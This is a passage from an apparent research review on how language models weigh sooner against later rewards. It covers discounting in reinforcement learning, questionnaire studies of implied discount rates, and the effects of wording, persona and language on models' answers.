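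Kevin therefore kept improving its work over more turns than it had trained on, even though its γ gave a score three turns later only 6.4% of its weight. This is less surprising given that an improvement also earns reward on the turn in which the model makes it. The comparison with the single-turn model doesn't isolate the effect of γ, since only Kevin was trained to revise its work. Baronio and colleagues measured whether the kernels worked and how fast they ran, which doesn't show how Kevin would choose between a modest result now and a better one later.

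When the main reward comes at the end of a task, a γ below 1 encourages the model to finish sooner. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax" because each unproductive turn delays every later reward by one turn. *IterResearch* (2025) describes an agent trained to answer research questions, with γ = 0.995 per step. If one attempt takes 5 steps and another takes 20, the third step earns 0.990 of the final reward in the first and 0.918 in the second. In the *IterResearch* experiments, discounting reduced the average number of steps by 5.7%. *ProCredit* also found that discounting led to shorter attempts.

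Discounting can have a similar effect within a single response. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounted the reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's answers became much shorter but stayed about as accurate. The paper proves that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policies are as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, use the fewest steps on average.

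A lower γ can make a faster, less accurate answer worth more than a slower, more accurate one. Suppose an agent can answer after 10 steps with a 90% chance of being right, or after 25 steps with a 95% chance. At γ = 0.999, the slower answer is worth more (0.927 against 0.891), but at γ = 0.995, the faster one is (0.856 against 0.838). Training at γ = 0.995 would therefore reinforce stopping early.

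According to the paper on mathematical reasoning, when the only reward comes at the end, a small penalty for each step is equivalent to discounting. A model trained with either might therefore learn only to use fewer tokens, rather than to prefer sooner outcomes in general.

### Fine-tuning a chosen preference

Fine-tuning can also target a preference more directly, by specifying how a model should choose between pairs of options. Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this for risk in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. All the options were annual investment portfolios, so none arrived sooner than another, and the results don't cover time preferences.

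Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and the target value of a portfolio was

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A higher β means more aversion to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and separately towards β = 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they used the difference in target value to set how likely the model should be to choose each one. For example, at the lower β, a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth 4.99, and one with 8% and 40% is worth 7.83, so the model should favour the second. At the higher β, they are worth 4.44 and 0.51, so it should favour the first.

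Buchanan and Foster report that the model's choices closely matched both targets. Both targets specified less risk aversion than the original model showed, which Buchanan and Foster estimated at a β of about 0.009.

The same approach could train a chosen discount rate k, with x/(1 + kt) as the target present value of an amount x received after t days. Suppose the model must choose between $100 now and $120 in 30 days. At k = 0.01 per day, the $120 is worth about $92 today, so the model should take the $100. At k = 0.001, it is worth about $117, so the model should wait. But if every training offer had a 30-day delay, a model could match the target for k = 0.001 by learning to wait whenever the later amount was at least 3% larger. This rule would fail for a one-year delay, when the model should wait only if the later amount is at least 36.5% larger.

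How the offer is presented could also matter. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without this fine-tuning and found that moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

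## Questionnaires: money sooner or later

To measure time preference in a language model, researchers often give it a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people. The model chooses between some money soon and more money later, and the researchers infer a discount rate from its answers. This method needs few resources and works even when the developer reveals nothing about training, but it measures only stated time preference.

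### From answers to a discount rate

The Kirby questionnaire consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. One of them is between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. A hyperbolic chooser values these equally when

55 = 75/(1 + 61k)

which gives a break-even k of about 0.006 per day. A chooser with k = 0.0016 values the $75 at about $68 today and waits. A chooser with k = 0.013 values it at about $42 and takes the $55. One answer therefore shows only whether k is above or below 0.006. The other items have different break-even values, so a full set of consistent answers narrows k down to a small range.

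Researchers can also look for indifference points, either by asking for one directly ("how much in a year would be as good as $100 now?") or by varying one of the sums until the choice changes. A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random, so researchers repeat the question and look for the sum at which the model takes each option half the time. Suppose the alternative is $1,000 in 30 days, and the model takes $920 now in 70% of runs but $900 now in only 40%. Its indifference point is about $907, which implies a k of about 0.0034. Researchers repeat this at several delays and choose the k whose curve best fits the points.

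This procedure produces a k even if the answers make no sense, so researchers also need consistency checks. Reversing the order of the options catches a model that always picks the one listed first. A longer delay should never make the same sum more attractive, and any sum of money should beat nothing.

### More impatient than people, or less

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models from 2023 and early 2024. Each model chose between a sum from $0 to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. One item offered $920 now or $1,000 in a month, so taking the $920 meant turning down a one-month return of almost 9%.

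Six of the nine models failed the consistency checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B gave values that did not fall steadily as the delay grew.

The other three, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Rachlin and colleagues. The hyperbolic curve accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini's, so Gemini's k is a poor summary of its choices. Ross and colleagues call the models' discounting irrational, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed rational rate, because the right rate depends on things like interest rates.

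*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with the Kirby questionnaire. The models tested had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for human controls. The reported gap is a factor of three to eight, which implies k values from about 0.0016 to 0.0043, and a model anywhere in that range would wait for the $75.

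Writing out reasoning before answering increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models consider dates when they clearly matter. They offered $20,000 in 6 months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in 10 years, and some prompts gave a deadline by which the money had to be useful. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on where that sum appeared in the prompt. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

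This casts some doubt on any k fitted to a small model's answers. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B's choices were stable when the order of the options changed, so they were not just noise. But a model can have a stable preference for one kind of offer without weighing the delay against the money.

### Implied interest rates

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, they tried every whole-dollar sum from $101 to $120. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

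They then found the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. With continuous compounding at 5%, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so a perfectly consistent chooser with that rate would take $100 now over $105 in a year, but would wait for $106. A reliability score measures how closely the model's choices match this sharp switch. A score of 0.95 means, roughly, that how often the model picks each option differs by an average of 5 percentage points from what the best-fitting interest rate predicts.

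The overall rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the implied rate at each delay for six of the models.

| Model | Overall | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
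| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |

Newer models were generally more reliable. Adding a name for the user made almost no difference in the six models tested with 36 names.

A model that can't do the arithmetic could still answer consistently, so Fish and colleagues added a competence check. They told the model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply, then offered sums just above and just below the break-even point. The 15 models given this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Fish and colleagues argue that the checks Ross and colleagues called a "competence test" mainly measured consistency.

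Many of the models had their highest implied rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may include compensation for the inconvenience of waiting. Suppose a model applies 5% interest and adds a flat 50 cents for any wait. Its implied rate would be 11.0% at one month, 6.0% at six months, 5.5% at one year and 5.1% at five years, which is much like GPT-4o's pattern.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) proposes hyperbolic discounting as the explanation. A simple hyperbola fits GPT-4o badly, because one that matched its 12.7% rate at one month would imply 12.0% at one year, about twice the measured rate. Present bias, modeled as a one-off 0.5% reduction in the value of any delayed payment, would fit about as well as the 50-cent charge. Larger sums would distinguish the two. For a choice between $1,000 now and slightly more in a month, the 50-cent charge would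 give an implied rate of only 5.6%, while the 0.5% reduction would still give 11%.

### Filling in the amount

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, questions from a survey of people in 53 countries. The models had to say how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The models' median answers were $105 and $259. For the seven models and 53 countries combined, the medians were $200 and $1,000.

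They analysed the answers with a formula in which a reward t years away keeps β × δ^t of its value. The factor β applies once to anything that isn't immediate, so a β below 1 indicates present bias, while δ is the ordinary discount factor per year. If X is the answer for one year and Y the answer for ten, then

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

Someone who answers $200 and $1,000 has a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60. Erdem and Ashok report that the models had a higher β (less present bias) and a higher δ (more patience) than people in almost every country.

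Some of the estimates look odd. Gemini's β was 1.13, which would mean that it gave extra weight to delayed money. Four other models had a δ above 1, which Erdem and Ashok take as a sign of incoherent reasoning. By their formula, a δ above 1 would require a model's requested amount to be higher after one year than after ten. This seems inconsistent with their table of medians, in which no model's amount is above $110 after one year or below $150 after ten.

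The answers look like interest calculations, although Erdem and Ashok had told the models that they didn't need to calculate. $100 grows to $259 in ten years at 10% a year, which matches the median answer. The one-year median of $105 corresponds to 5%, and the lowest ten-year median, $150, is what 5% simple interest would give. A model that used 5% for the short question and 10% for the long one would have a β of about 1.05 without giving any special weight to the future.

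### Changing the distance to both rewards

A low discount rate doesn't rule out present bias. The usual test is to compare a choice between two distant rewards with the same choice moved closer to the present, as in the example of the stranger offering a million dollars.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included a test for hyperbolic discounting in a benchmark of 30 human biases. They placed 20 models in the role of managers and gave them pairs of questions that were nearly identical, except that one question in each pair contained a feature meant to produce the bias. For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the answer shifts in the direction seen in people. A shift from 4 to 3 in that direction on a seven-point scale would score 0.25.

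The average for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Phi-3.5 scored 0.80, GPT-4o 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. These averages measure how far the answers moved, but not how often a model reversed its choice. A small shift in every pair can give the same score as a large shift in a few.

A score near zero isn't good evidence of consistency over time either. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.00, but so would a program that answers at random, and this model failed to choose any option in a third of all the benchmark's tests.

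| Study | Models and date | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023 to early 2024) | $1,000 after 1 month to 50 years, or a smaller sum now | Steeper discounting than in people |
| Malberg and colleagues | 20 models (tested in 2024) | Paired questions for managers | Average bias of 0.24, from 0.00 to 0.80 |
| Erdem and Ashok | 7 models (tested in 2025) | Sum after 1 or 10 years that matches $100 now | Medians of $105 and $259, more patient than almost all of 53 countries |
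| Fish and colleagues | 16 models (May 2024 to November 2025) | $100 now or more after 1 month to 5 years, on a user's behalf | Implied interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Models including one of 4 billion and one of 8 billion parameters (2026 study) | Kirby questionnaire | k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people |

### Why the results clash

Part of the disagreement is about people. The next table shows each finding as the sum in one year that would match $100 now. The Kirby figures are extrapolations, because the longest delay in that questionnaire is about six months.

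| Choosers | Sum in one year that matches $100 now |
|---|---|
| Human controls on the Kirby questionnaire (k = 0.013) | about $575 |
| Models on the Kirby questionnaire (k from 0.0016 to 0.0043) | about $160 to $260 |
| Median of the 53 countries and seven models | $200 |
| The seven models in that comparison | $100 to $110 |
| The 16 models that chose for a user | $103 to $113 |

The two human figures differ by a factor of almost three. The models that took the Kirby questionnaire look very patient next to its human controls, but about as patient as people in the international survey. So a claim that models are more or less patient than people means little unless it names the comparison group. Ross and colleagues used a third group.

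The three models in the earliest study might have been so impatient because they were older, but none of the studies gave the same questionnaire to those models and to recent ones. Newer models aren't always more patient. In Fish and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models went from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's went from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

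The range of delays can even determine whether a model or a person looks more patient. Suppose a model discounts at 10% a year, compounded, and a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0027 per day, so that $200 in a year is worth about $100 now to the person. The model would accept $909 now instead of $1,000 in one year, while the person would accept about $500, so the model looks more patient. If the $1,000 is 50 years away, the model would accept about $9 and the person about $20, which makes the model look less patient. Ross and colleagues included delays of up to 50 years, so exponential discounting over long delays could explain some of the steep discounting they found. This is a guess, though, because they report a near-perfect hyperbolic fit for GPT-4 and don't compare it with an exponential one.

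The sums offered also limit what a study can find. Fish and colleagues offered no more than $120 at a one-year delay. A chooser with the same k as the Kirby controls would have taken the $100 in every choice at all four delays, so the study could have shown only that the chooser's discount rate was very high.

The studies also differed in the form of answer they required. Ross and colleagues had models choose and then give a reason, Erdem and Ashok asked for only a number, and Fish and colleagues told models to think the decision through. These differences can't fully explain why the results differ, because models that answered without reasoning first produced both the steepest discounting and some of the shallowest. Still, asking for a number may encourage a model to calculate interest when a choice between two sums would not.

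Finally, a model may recognise the questionnaire. The Kirby items and the classic discounting experiments appear in many published papers, which are probably in the training data. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments but say they can't rule out that models had memorised them. But a model that repeated typical human answers should have had a k near 0.013 on the Kirby questionnaire. It could instead have learned that psychologists treat a low k as a sign of self-control, and answered accordingly.

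### Whose preference the answer expresses

A more serious objection is that even perfectly consistent answers may not reflect how the model itself values later outcomes. The model may be predicting what a person would say, advising the user, or repeating a textbook result.

The models were clearly not predicting the median person in the international survey, who wanted about $200 after a year, while the models' answer was $105. Since pretraining rewards accurate prediction of human text, they might have been predicting someone else, such as a financial columnist or a student answering an exam question.

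Fish and colleagues asked for a choice on a user's behalf, so their results are most naturally read as advice. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It explained that the user might need the cash for an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 was hardly worth the effort of tracking the payment. These reasons concern the user's circumstances and the risk of the promise. The explanation may not be what caused the choice, but nothing in it suggests that the model gives less weight to next month.

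Fish and colleagues designed the test for settings where people delegate economic decisions to a model, and they leave open whether the same interest rate would appear in other contexts. For delegated decisions, it doesn't matter much whether the rate reflects a preference or a habit in how the model gives advice.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between choosing and advising. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, and separately to advise each of them. As an adviser, GPT-4 recommended less aversion to losses for senior citizens than for the others, but when playing the characters, it became less averse to losses both as a teenager and as a senior citizen. The experiment covered only gambles, so the effect on choices over time is unknown. Erdem and Ashok asked models for "your own preference", but the answers still look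 like interest calculations.

Money is a poor reward for separating these possibilities, even with people. Suppose an impatient person can borrow at 5% and has to choose between $100 now and $120 in a year. They should take the $120, borrow about $114 against it, and spend that immediately. Their impatience affects when they spend the money, but not which offer they should take. A sensible person with access to a bank would therefore switch from the earlier payment to the later one when the return for waiting reaches around the bank's interest rate. If a model's answers imply a rate of 5%, they may reflect only what the model has learned about roughly what banks charge or pay.

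### Telling these explanations apart

One way to test this is to tell the model in some runs that the user's savings account pays 2% and in others that it pays 8%, without saying which rate to apply. If the model is giving financial advice, the amount in a year that it treats as equal to $100 today should rise from about $102 to about $108. If it is repeating a remembered answer, the amount should stay the same. The competence check shows that recent models can apply a stated rate, but not which rate they would choose here, because its prompts specified what the user wanted.

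New items could test for memorization. A choice between $50 today and $62 in 40 days has a break-even k of 0.006, the same as that of the Kirby item with $55 and $75. If a model answers the familiar item one way and several new items with the same break-even value the other way, memorization is a likely cause. The sums should stay close to the originals, since the amount could also affect the choice.

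A researcher could test for prediction by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how a typical person would choose, and comparing the result with the model's own choices. If the answers matched at every delay, that would suggest the model is predicting people in both cases. The comparison would be more informative if the researcher also varied which people the model was likely to predict, for instance by changing the language of the question, as Goli and Singh (2024) did.

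It would also help to replace money with rewards that nobody can borrow or save, such as a user finishing a project sooner or a patient having fewer days of pain. A model that merely applies a market interest rate has no obvious rate for days of pain. If a model discounted them at the same 5% as dollars, whether choosing for itself or for someone else, a general time preference would become a more plausible explanation.

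Even that result could come from a habit the model learned from financial writing and applied too widely. But Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour, so that an agent prefers whatever it reliably chooses. Under that definition, such a habit would count as a preference wherever the model acted on it.

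## How wording, persona and language change the answers

A model's stated time preference can change a good deal when the same choice is presented differently. Researchers have tested this by rewording the offers, translating the questions and telling models to play a character. If the answers change, a discount rate fitted to the answers from one prompt describes the model only under that prompt.

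### The same choices in 22 languages

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023, later published in *Marketing Science*), Goli and Singh tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The tokens were an imaginary currency, so the reward was the same in every language. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the return for waiting from 5% to 200% a year. Neither reward was immediate, so present bias should not have affected the choices.

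At any given delay, GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait when the later reward was larger, even though offers for a three-year wait ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. It took the later reward 22% of the time on average. When both rewards came on the same date, it chose the larger one 74% of the time, and more often as the difference grew. Goli and Singh conclude that it put the earlier date first and compared amounts only when the dates were equal. No discount rate describes this rule. GPT-3.5 also chose the smaller reward in 26% of the same-date questions, which suggests that some of its behaviour was random.

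GPT-4 did respond to the amounts, so Goli and Singh estimated an annual discount rate R for it. They gave a reward r that arrives after d months the value

V = r/(1 + R)^(d/12)

and assumed that the probability of choosing the sooner reward is

V(sooner)^(1/μ) / [V(sooner)^(1/μ) + V(later)^(1/μ)]

The second parameter, μ, measures noise in the model's choices. Suppose R is 200% and the model chooses between 1,000 tokens in a month and 2,000 tokens a year after that. The later reward is then worth two-thirds as much as the sooner one. The model would wait about 2% of the time if μ were 0.1, and about 31% of the time if μ were 0.5. Estimating R and μ together helps avoid mistaking random answers for patience.

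In another version, Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before stating its choice. A language model produces each word based on the text so far, so reasons written first can affect the choice that follows. Asking for reasons first raised how often GPT-4 chose the later option from 16% to 34.5%.

The table shows 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4's R, with languages grouped by how strongly they mark the future. German marks it weakly, so people can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow". English speakers usually need "will" or "going to", which makes English a strong-marking language.

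| GPT-4's instructions | Weak future marking (10 languages) | Strong future marking (12 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose only | 171.5% to 194.8% | 194.8% to 221.0% |
| Give reasons, then choose | 120.6% to 136.7% | 130.1% to 147.0% |

GPT-4 was more patient in languages with weak future marking, and GPT-3.5 was slightly more patient in them too. This matches a 2013 study by Chen, which linked weak future marking to saving and other future-oriented behaviour in people.

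The evidence that grammar has an effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The two intervals overlap for the choices GPT-4 made after giving reasons. If the estimates are independent, the gap for those choices is about 1.7 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for the choices without reasons. The intervals also come from thousands of answers, but grammar varies only between the 22 languages, several of which are closely related, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. The ranking of languages by patience changed a lot when GPT-4 gave reasons. Another copy of GPT had translated the prompts, so differences in translation may also have affected the answers.

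Grammar may not explain the pattern in people either. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Language and economic behaviour* that English speakers who make more use of the future tense discount the future less. They suggest that words expressing uncertainty, such as "may" and "might", explain the pattern better than tense does.

Asking for reasons changed R far more than the language group did. Even when asked for reasons, GPT-4 was less patient than people in the studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison, where the rates were all below 100%. The imaginary currency does not explain this, because GPT-4's rate was still 119% with US dollars in English and no request for reasons, against 4% to 30% in human studies. But the human controls on the Kirby questionnaire, who would want about $575 in a year instead of $100 now, were less patient than any of GPT-4's rates in the table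 would imply.

Goli and Singh also analysed what GPT-4 wrote and found that it discussed risk and uncertainty more as the extra delay grew, and about 21% less in languages with strong future marking. They suggest that attitudes to risk might explain the difference between languages. But GPT-4 was less willing to wait in languages with strong future marking, so if worry about risk made it impatient, one would expect it to discuss risk more in those languages.

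### Newer tests of language and country

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are outdated, and there seems to be no published repeat of the 22-language experiment with recent models. The closest later test is *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked six models whether they would accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language had by far the largest effect of any change to the prompt. It affected even a Llama model that barely reacted to the other changes. The differences between languages did not clearly follow the cost of living where people speak them. In other languages, the models' choices also depended less sharply on the sum offered, so part of the effect was a loss of consistency rather than a change in patience.

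Prompting a model in someone's own language does not necessarily bring its answers closer to theirs. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated attitudes to risk with those of real respondents, most of whom had answered in Chinese. The simulated attitudes were further from the real ones when the prompt was in Chinese than in English.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt in English and changed only the user's country, for 193 countries. In the prompt, the user has arrived at an appointment and can get between $1 and $25 back by waiting an hour, and the model has to accept or refuse on the user's behalf. The paper estimated the amount at which the model switched from refusing to accepting for each country.

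The researchers ran the test with the original prompt and two paraphrases. They also compared each country's payment with its average income and with a patience score from human surveys. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between countries that each measure accounts for.

| Model | Average payment, Africa | Average payment, Europe | R² with income | R² with patience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
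| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 gave similar answers under all three wordings, but the other three models did not. Mistral Large 3's average for each continent was between $9 and $18 under two of the wordings, but under the third the model gave the $25 limit for all 193 countries. Random sampling is unlikely to explain so large a change, because He and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to 0.

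These payments measure the value of an hour, not a discount rate. Someone who gives next year's rewards full weight might still want $20 to sit in a waiting room. That may be one reason the payments follow income more closely than patience.

### Playing a character for 20 cents

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner one, paid in one week, started at 20 cents and fell by a cent with each question, to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to reply only with the number of the first question in which it would choose to wait.

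An instruction about who the model was or how it should think came before the list. Some instructions told it to be a man, a woman, an AI assistant or a human who had forgotten being an AI. Others placed it in Iran, the USA, Europe or a national disaster, or made it a finance minister. One told it to be "future-oriented", and another told it to be "present-oriented".

Mazyaki and colleagues turned each answer into a discount factor for the three extra weeks. A factor of 0.95 means that 19 cents a week from now is worth as much as 20 cents four weeks from now. Their manipulability score is the average factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.33.

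Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came near it. Both models also became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o's and the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely. The country did not affect any model's answers. The abstract mentions a comparison with human decision-makers, but the paper reports no human results.

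The stakes were so small that the results may not generalize to larger sums. A cent is hardly worth the trouble of remembering a payment, and people also discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The steps in the list are also very coarse. A model that switches at the second question, because it would wait three weeks for one extra cent, could have an annual discount rate of 4% or 140%. All 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested would probably fall in that step if they applied the same interest rates to cents.

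Asking only for a switching point creates further problems. A model might wait for 20 cents rather than take 19 sooner, yet refuse to wait when the sooner payment is only 17, and a single number would hide that inconsistency. The model also has to imagine its answers to eight questions and count correctly. In one explanation, a Qwen3 model described the sooner payment as arriving one week earlier instead of three. A higher number means less patience, so a model that simply associated "future" with later questions would appear less patient instead of more. This might explain some of the reversed results, though nobody has tested it.

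A high score is also mainly evidence that a model follows instructions. To reach 0.33, a model told to be present-oriented has to be as impatient as the list allows, even if few real people are that impatient. A larger change therefore scores higher, even when it is less accurate.

Mazyaki and colleagues also claim that the two successful models think of themselves as future-oriented, because they chose patiently when told to act as an AI assistant. But the models could equally have been playing the part of an AI, as they played the part of a minister. When the researchers later asked for reasons, a DeepSeek model replied that it had estimated a typical human answer. It had switched at question 7 the first time and question 5 the second, and described both as plausible for a person. Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the suspicion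 that questionnaires often measure models' predictions about people.

### Rewording the offer

Psychologists have found many ways to change people's patience by presenting a choice differently. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint on PsyArXiv, reports that language models respond to three of them:

- The magnitude effect: larger sums make choosers more patient.
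- The sign effect: choosers discount future losses less steeply than future gains.
- The hidden-zero effect: choosers become more patient when the offer spells out that taking the money now means getting nothing later.

The last effect is the best evidence that wording alone matters, because the added words don't change what anyone receives. The other two appear when the outcomes themselves change, so a consistent chooser could show them. For example, the flat 50-cent charge for waiting that might explain GPT-4o's implied interest rates would also produce a magnitude effect, because 50 cents is a much larger share of $10 than of $1,000.

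In the preprint, the models did not show the decimal effect, in which people's patience depends on whether the amounts are round numbers. They also discounted exponentially, unlike people. The preprint argues from these two differences that the models were not just repeating published findings. The exponential discounting is the stronger evidence, since hyperbolic discounting is much better known than the decimal effect. But it conflicts with the near-perfect hyperbolic fit that Ross and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

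The preprint's explanation is that models represent large sums of money as closer in meaning to words about delay and the future. Mentioning a large sum might therefore, by association, make a model more likely to choose the later option. The evidence so far is correlational, and it would be more convincing if changing the association also changed the choice.

The order of the options is easier to study. Goli and Singh listed the sooner reward first in half of their trials because GPT models tend to favour whatever comes first. This balances the bias without removing it. A model that always picked the first option would wait in exactly half of the trials and might appear moderately patient. Buchanan and Foster used a more direct check in their work on investment choices. They tested whether a model was equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same portfolio, and this was one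 of the checks models did worst on. A researcher could use the same check for time preferences by offering $100 in 30 days as both option A and option B. Any consistent preference between them would have to come from the label or the position.

Less research has examined the format of the delay. Stevens et al. (2021) review evidence that people focus on numbers and neglect units, so the same cost can seem more acceptable when stated per day than per month. There seems to be no published test of whether a language model treats "60 days" like "two months", although one would be easy to run.

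More information doesn't necessarily remove a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as either lives saved or lives lost. They could first open cards with further details. This reduced the effect of the wording in most models, but brought the gap between the two wordings within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards. In two models, the gap stayed between 28 and 66 points. These choices involved risk, not delay, so the effect sizes may not carry over to time preferences.

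### What unstable answers could mean

Before interpreting a change in a model's discount rate, researchers should check that its choices fit a discount rate at all. If they do, the model should become more likely to wait as the later reward grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show the expected pattern across delays and amounts. For GPT-3.5 or models like these, a persona that "raises the discount rate" may only have made the model choose the sooner reward more often.

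If a model passes this check, its answers could still vary because noise and small biases mask a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster found something like this for risk. Models ranked portfolios in a fairly stable order, but presentation changed how strongly they preferred one to another, which affected their choices only when two options were nearly equal. Suppose listing an option first doubles its odds of being chosen. An option the model would otherwise choose 50% of the time rises to 67%, while one it would choose 95% of the time rises only to 97%. If noise and small biases are the cause, rewording should change close choices but not easy ones, and averages over two separate sets of paraphrases should give about the same discount rate. The recent models that Fish and colleagues tested seem closest to this pattern, since most were quite consistent and naming the user hardly changed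 their answers.

The model might instead have no single preference. Wordings with the same content would then lead to clearly different rates, each repeatable, and would reverse even easy choices. By Thornley and colleagues' behavioural definition, such a model has a different time preference in each context. Mistral Large 3 is a good candidate, at least for the value of an hour. Averaging over paraphrases wouldn't help, because the average would depend on which paraphrases the researcher wrote. Other preferences can be just as malleable. For example, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) changed how models shared money by masking the social context.

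A third possibility is that the model is rightly adapting to the person described. If so, its answers should change with facts about that person but stay the same when the researcher rewords those facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 meet both conditions in the test with 193 countries. The changes should also match real differences between people. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) reports an average k of 0.009 in a Japanese sample and 0.038 in an American one. $100 in 30 days is worth about $79 now at the Japanese rate and $47 at the American rate. A model that simulates people accurately should show a gap of roughly this size between a Japanese and an American persona.

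A question in Japanese suggests a user in Japan, so the effects of language and country are easy to confuse. Researchers could separate them by asking in English about a user in Japan and in Japanese about a user in the United States. If the discount rate changed with the country, the better explanation would be that the model adapts to the user. If it changed with the language, the cause would more likely be the model's training text or its weaker command of that language.

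Even accurate adaptation may not be what a user wants. A model that predicts the average person in a country will be wrong about many people there. GLM-5.2 would accept about $1.10 for an hour of an African user's time with no information about that user's income, and He and colleagues note that people could see such differences as unfair. An adviser might also do better to correct a client's impatience than to copy it. The stable part of a model that adapts is the rule that links descriptions of people to discount rates, and that rule may not include a rate of the model's own.

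## Comparing models by size, tuning and reasoning

Making a model larger, tuning it on human feedback or training it to reason could each affect how it weighs later outcomes. Researchers have mostly looked for these effects by comparing finished models. These models tend to differ in several ways at once, so researchers can rarely attribute a difference in their answers to a single cause.

### Larger models and the hyperbolic curve

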